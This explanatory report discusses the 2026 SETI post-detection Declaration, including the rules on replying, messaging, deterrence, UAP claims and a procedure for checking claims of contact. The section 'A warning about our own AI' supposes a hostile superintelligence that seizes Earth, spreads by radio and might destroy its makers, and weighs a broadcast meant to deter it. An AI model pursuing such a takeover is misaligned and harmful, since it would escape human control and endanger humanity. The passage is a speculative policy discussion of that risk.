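| Replying | Not before international consultations | Not without seeking the consent of a body such as the UN | Not until consultations through the UN have finished |

### The eight principles

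Under Principle 1, discoverers should have more than one organisation examine the evidence, at several facilities and with different instruments and methods. Different instruments matter because two telescopes with the same receiver and software can make the same mistake. The wording ("should ideally include") has to be flexible because a signal may stop before a second telescope can observe it. The principle also includes a warning that further study may never settle the matter.

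Principle 2 covers what researchers say in the meantime. They may keep quiet about an ongoing check, but they may also need to talk about it to dispel rumours. If they report a candidate and it turns out to have an ordinary cause, they should say so promptly. This principle is more realistic than the 2010 ban on premature disclosure. In *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* (Cooper, 2026), Garrett points out that news of the first detection of gravitational waves leaked before publication, as news of blc1 did.

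Under the same principle, individual scientists may refuse to deal with the media, and their institutions should protect their safety and careers. The Academy had harassment and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) in mind. Protecting researchers should also improve the checking, because someone who expects threats has a reason to drop an interesting candidate. Garrett reports that colleagues have drafted separate guidelines on researchers' safety and on how to communicate risk.

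Under Principle 3, once the investigators agree that the evidence is due to extraterrestrial intelligence, the discoverers should promptly tell the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General, and should have the opportunity to make the first announcement. They should also send a list of organisations a peer-reviewed report with their data, their analysis and any message they found. Astronomy's *The real disclosure day* describes several of these organisations as additions. They have been added since the 2010 version, but two of the article's examples, the Committee on Space Research and the International Institute of Space Law, were on the 1989 list.

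The weak point of Principle 3 is its standard of proof, because the discoverers themselves judge whether the degree of certainty is credible, and they have the most to gain from a discovery. Consensus among the other investigators is some protection, provided the discoverers didn't choose only investigators who were likely to agree. It is also unclear what the Secretary-General would do with the news. The 1989 version based the duty to inform the Secretary-General on the Outer Space Treaty, under which governments agreed to inform the UN about their space exploration, but the treaty gives no instructions for a message from aliens.

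Principles 4 and 5 are about preserving the evidence. Researchers should store the data in at least two places far apart, share their methods and code, and keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. Cooper notes that a careful archive would help answer people who later called the discovery a hoax. If the evidence is a radio signal, governments should also agree to protect its frequency, since our own transmitters could drown it out.

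Under Principle 6, the Academy's SETI committee will maintain a subcommittee of experts in science, ethics, law, social science and communication. It can advise governments and the public but can't make decisions for them. The 1989 version also called for an expert committee, and the 2010 version mentioned a task group. The 2026 drafters described the subcommittee as re-established, which suggests that the earlier arrangements had lapsed.

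Principle 7 rules out a reply until international consultations have finished. Under Principle 8, researchers should be honest, obey the law, and work with ethicists and legal authorities on rules for handling the evidence.

The new version no longer mentions the Rio scale, so journalists will lose a simple number to quote. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning, one of the drafters, said in a talk that a commitment to up-to-date science and risk communication had replaced it (summarised in Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026, *What Happens After First Contact*).

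### Rules that bind nobody

The Declaration has no legal force, and nobody signs the 2026 version. Its drafters decided that everyone in SETI should share responsibility for the rules. This avoids dividing researchers into members and outsiders, but researchers no longer promise to follow the rules, as signatories of the 2010 version did.

The discoverer may also never have read the rules. Garrett told Cooper that an astronomer looking for something else is more likely than a SETI researcher to make the discovery.

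Voluntary rules can still work when following them is in people's interest. A discoverer who wants to be believed needs independent confirmation anyway, and an inexperienced one would probably welcome a ready-made plan. But someone who wants to be the first human to answer an alien message gains nothing by following the rule against replying, and would need only one transmitter to break it.

### Whether to answer a signal

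The drafters found the rule on replies the hardest to agree on. Their October 2024 draft was stricter than the 2010 version, and their August 2025 draft offered a weaker alternative. The final text says that "no reply should be sent" pending the outcome of consultations through the UN and other broadly representative bodies. It does not say what should happen if the consultations end without agreement.

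The International Academy of Astronautics said in 1989, and again in 2026, that a separate agreement would set out how the consultations should work. The closest thing to one is its *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995), which would have the UN General Assembly consider deciding whether to send a message, after hearing from the UN's space committee and others. Any message would be sent on behalf of all humankind, and the public would see it first. Governments would not send a message, or help anyone else send one, until the consultations had taken place. The Academy presented the declaration to the space committee in 2000, but it remains a draft.

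The best argument for waiting is that a reply would affect everyone and nobody could take it back. Waiting would also do little harm in most cases. If the senders were 100 light years away, ten years of consultation would lengthen a 200-year exchange by 5%. This second argument fails for a probe in the solar system, which might expect an answer within hours.

The best argument against the rule is that the consultations might never end. The 1995 draft aims for recommendations that reflect a consensus, which would let a few determined governments block a reply indefinitely. Garrett thinks the Academy's SETI committee would advise against replying, though he says scientists are no better placed than anyone else to decide what humanity should do after a discovery.

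### Whether to send the first message

A footnote to the Declaration excludes messages sent before any detection, a practice known as messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI). The rules therefore discourage scientists from answering a civilisation that has already contacted us, but they don't cover broadcasts to stars where no one has detected a civilisation.

Douglas Vakoch, president of METI International, defends treating the two differently. In *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'* (Boyle, 2026), he says the UN and similar bodies have so far refused to make the subject a priority and would do so only after a confirmed detection. He thinks that until then, people who want to make first contact should go ahead with the help of experts. In *SETI experts update their protocols for Disclosure Day* (Boyle, 2026), he adds that messaging scientists have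 always wanted a worldwide discussion but, like SETI scientists, can't get access to the UN.

Vakoch has a point, because requiring permission from a body that won't discuss the question amounts to a ban. A more general argument for sending is that if every civilisation only listens, none will ever hear anything.

Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017) argues that critics of messaging such as Jim Benford and David Brin would welcome contact, but object to sending signals in all directions without thinking about who might receive them. Their case is stronger when many groups can transmit. Suppose twenty groups each estimate the danger honestly, and each will transmit if its estimate is low enough. The group with the lowest estimate then decides for everyone, and that group is the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

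### Would anyone attack us?

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens*, used the logic of nuclear deterrence to estimate the danger that a civilisation that discovers us might destroy us in case we become a threat. Such an attack is easy to imagine because a one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light would hit with the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the energy of all the world's nuclear weapons.

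Korhonen argues that the attacker would have to succeed at four things to escape punishment. It must find all of our important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy our ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking any third civilisation that might treat it as a danger. If these are independent, the chance of punishment is:

P(punished) = 1 − P(finds targets) × P(hits them) × P(destroys our ability to retaliate) × P(no third party strikes)

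An attacker who was 95% sure of each would still face an 18.5% chance of punishment. At 90%, the chance rises to 34%. Korhonen looked to the Cold War to judge whether this would deter anyone, since the prospect of losing even a few cities was enough then. He suggests that a threat of 1% to 10% of total loss might be enough.

Long delays also put the attacker at a disadvantage. With a million civilisations spread evenly through the galaxy, the average distance between neighbours would be about 200 light years. Our signal would take 200 years to arrive, and the attack would take at least another 200 to reach us. By then we might have settlements that the attacker didn't know about. Even if only 5,000 people survived, they could repopulate the Earth in about 1,400 years by growing at 1% a year (Korhonen says a little over 700), which is a short time for an attacker who wanted lasting safety.

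He concludes that sending messages is fairly safe. A paranoid civilisation would also have to consider that our message might be bait, sent by a far stronger civilisation to expose aggressors. He is more worried about interstellar probes, because an alien astronomer might not be able to tell one from a weapon.

The calculation is much less reassuring if the attacker is a superintelligence. If it were 99.9% sure of each step, its chance of being punished would be only 0.4%, below the range that Korhonen thinks might deter an attack. He answers that a civilisation we could never harm would gain no security by destroying us. But a preventive attacker fears what we may become, so it would want to strike while we are still weak. The delay protects us well against an attacker 200 light years away, but one 10 light years away could reach us about 20 years after we transmitted.

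Korhonen also admits that his analysis leaves out accidents and attacks motivated by ideology, and that we know almost nothing about how aliens reason. His argument is strongest against the claim that any civilisation that noticed us would probably attack. It doesn't show that messaging would benefit us, and a civilisation that suspected a trap would probably not reply either.

### A warning about our own AI

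A more unusual proposal is to warn other civilisations that humans may soon build a hostile superintelligence, and that they should not run any program from Earth until they have established that no such machine controls the planet. The warning would travel at the speed of light, so no signal the machine sent later could overtake it.

Supporters think this might protect us as well. A machine that planned to seize Earth and then spread by radio would expect to gain less if its next targets were on their guard. The message could also ask other civilisations to treat a machine well only if it had treated its makers well, which would give the machine a reason to spare us. This could work even if nobody was listening, as long as the machine couldn't be sure of that. Some supporters would aim the message at the Andromeda galaxy, so that the machine could not learn for millions of years whether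 anyone had received it.

The main objection is that a superintelligence could think of all this without our help. If it already believed that powerful aliens might punish it, our broadcast would hardly change that belief, and if it didn't, a faint signal would not persuade it. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so a signal would need about 600 million times as much power to be as strong on arrival there as at a star 100 light years away. The warning might also harm us if we built a friendly superintelligence, because anyone who had heard it would distrust whatever we sent next. The warning would be a first message, so the 2026 Declaration does not cover it.

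### Claims that no agreed procedure covers

The Declaration applies to searches based on astronomy and related fields and expressly excludes unidentified phenomena in the atmosphere. According to Cooper, most of the committee thought claims about UFOs were not scientifically rigorous enough to include, though some members, including Avi Loeb, disagreed. Garrett put the boundary at an altitude of 100 kilometres because the committee's expertise is in looking for intelligence beyond the atmosphere. The rules would therefore apply to an alien probe in orbit but not to the same probe once it descended to 50 kilometres.

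That is a sensible limit for a committee of SETI specialists, but most claims of contact come in forms the Declaration does not cover. If someone receives a message in a vision, from a chatbot or in a leaked file, there is no agreed procedure for who should check it, what would count as confirmation or who should be told. Government offices such as AARO investigate objects, not messages. The Debrief's *"Disclosure Day" in Real Life* reports that a charity, the uNHIdden Foundation, has issued guidance on preparing the public for a disclosure, which is a separate task from checking whether the disclosure is true.

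The risk of ridicule also gives scientists a reason to avoid the subject. The American Institute of Physics reported that members of a NASA panel on unidentified phenomena had been ridiculed online, even though the panel called an extraterrestrial origin a "hypothesis of last resort".

### Why debunking may not be enough

The philosopher Tony Milligan thinks that unfounded claims of alien visits are a problem for society even if no alien has ever come here. Milligan (2024), in *Equivocal encounters*, gives three reasons:

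1. These beliefs have moved from the fringe into politics, where they have put enough pressure on the US government to make it release documents.
2. They create background noise that makes it harder for scientists to explain their work to the public.
3. They become mixed up with indigenous peoples' stories about their origins. This makes the original stories harder to recover, and harms relations between astronomers and the communities on whose land some observatories stand.

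Scientists have usually responded by debunking a prominent claim from time to time. Milligan argues that debunking has failed if the beliefs have become mainstream. That doesn't quite follow, because we don't know how many people would hold them if nobody had debunked anything. His better argument is that in a democracy, scientists owe the public an answer to a concern that so many people share, even if the answer is that there are no aliens and no cover-up.

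He suggests that scientists may eventually need a research programme to examine possible alien objects. The programme should produce useful science even if it never finds an alien, and it should avoid sensational publicity. Its researchers should argue from the best explanation instead of from loose analogies, and prefer explanations without aliens until there is good evidence that aliens exist. His model is the work on 'Oumuamua, an object from interstellar space that Loeb suggested might be a derelict craft. Most astronomers did not believe Loeb, but they learned something by looking for a natural explanation of the object's unusual motion.

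Milligan doesn't expect the programme to find any visitors, and he takes no position on whether it is needed yet. He admits that it might attract attention and add to the noise it is meant to reduce. It would also leave most claims of contact unexamined, since it would exclude stories of abduction and study objects, which someone who hears a voice can't provide.

Durham University's *Declaration on SETI and UAP Research*, from 2025, says in five articles that both subjects are legitimate fields of research, that work on them must be rigorous and transparent, and that journals and universities must overcome objections based on reputation. It also says that research should be independent of governments and private institutions, and should include campaigning for these aims. More than 390 people have endorsed it, including Loeb and Steven Dick. Some endorsers work in unrelated occupations, such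 as an undertaker and a maker of tower clocks, so the number shows public interest more than expert agreement.

The declaration is right that fear of ridicule is a bad reason to reject a paper, but it gives no test for telling whether an editor rejected one for that reason or because the evidence was poor. It also says that nobody should presume any discipline's methods to be superior. That is reasonable when studying why people believe in visitors, but an orbital calculation is better than an interview for finding out whether a light was a satellite. Milligan's preference for explanations without aliens is a more useful starting point, as long as people abandon it when the evidence is good enough.

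### A graded response to any claim

None of these sources gives a procedure for every kind of claim. The following one is this report's own synthesis, which combines the Declaration's rules on evidence with Milligan's requirements and the earlier arguments about proof and unverified senders:

1. **Record it.** Save the original material before anyone interprets it, including any predictions, and give a dated copy to someone who has no stake in the claim.
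2. **Look for ordinary explanations.** Allow for causes that nobody has thought of yet, and for how many similar claims there would be if no contact had ever happened.
3. **Ask for a proof that anyone can check.** This could be a position in the sky, the factors of a huge number or a fact that nobody on Earth knows.
4. **Have strangers repeat the check.** They should use different equipment and should not depend on the first team's word.
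5. **Act only as far as the evidence reaches.** Evidence that a sender exists justifies announcing the discovery, but not obeying the sender.

In a talk reported by Blue Marble Space and Lau, Denning warned that constant speculation about aliens will shape how people see a real discovery. This is partly why recording comes first. If only an interpretation survives, nobody can check what the speculation has distorted.

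The first three steps must take little effort because there are so many claims. An institute could publish a 400-digit number that nobody knows how to factor and invite anyone to send in its factors. Ten thousand claimants would be hardly more trouble than one. If a claimant's superintelligence refused to factor the number, the claimant could keep their belief, but the claim would go no further.

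This procedure would miss a real contact that happened once and left nothing to check. That is a serious drawback, but a rule that accepted such contacts would also have to accept every sincere but mistaken report of the same kind.

Suppose a telescope picks up a narrow tone from the direction of a star 80 light years away. The astronomers save the raw data in two places, then point the telescope elsewhere and search for interference at related frequencies. If, as before, the prior odds of contact are one to a million and ordinary causes have a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing such a signal, the odds of contact are now at best one to a thousand. The astronomers should therefore call the signal only a candidate.

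They cannot question the sender, but anyone else can use the star's position and the frequency to look for the tone. Suppose teams in two other countries find it with different receivers and software, and this cuts the chance of an ordinary cause to one in a hundred million. The odds could now be as high as 100 to 1 in favour of contact. That is enough to justify announcing the discovery, telling the UN and asking governments to keep the frequency clear, but not replying, because nobody can infer the sender's aims from a bare tone. If the tone had stopped before anyone else could observe it, the right course would have been to publish the data and call the signal unexplained.

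Suppose a man tells a newspaper that a being from outside our universe is speaking to him through a chatbot. He says it has given him a new mathematical proof and warned him that a certain dam will fail within a month. Someone should save the whole conversation, note which version of the program he used, and file a dated copy of the prediction. If he is frightened or not sleeping, he needs help whether or not the claim is true. Mocking him would discourage other people from coming forward.

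There are strong ordinary explanations here. AI systems can produce new proofs, and this chatbot may have read a report about cracks in the dam. So the investigators ask for the factors of the 400-digit number. If the being says that such tests are beneath it, they stop pursuing the claim, because this being wants people to believe it and so has a reason to take the test. If it gives the right factors, another team should choose a new number and run the chatbot on a computer with no network connection.

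The dam's engineers don't have to wait for any of this. They can check their own instruments, which might take an hour. If the readings show that the dam is moving, they should lower the water, whoever sent the warning. If the readings show nothing wrong, they should not evacuate the valley. If the dam did fail on the day the chatbot named, investigators would need to know how many other disasters chatbots had predicted that month before treating the correct prediction as evidence of anything.
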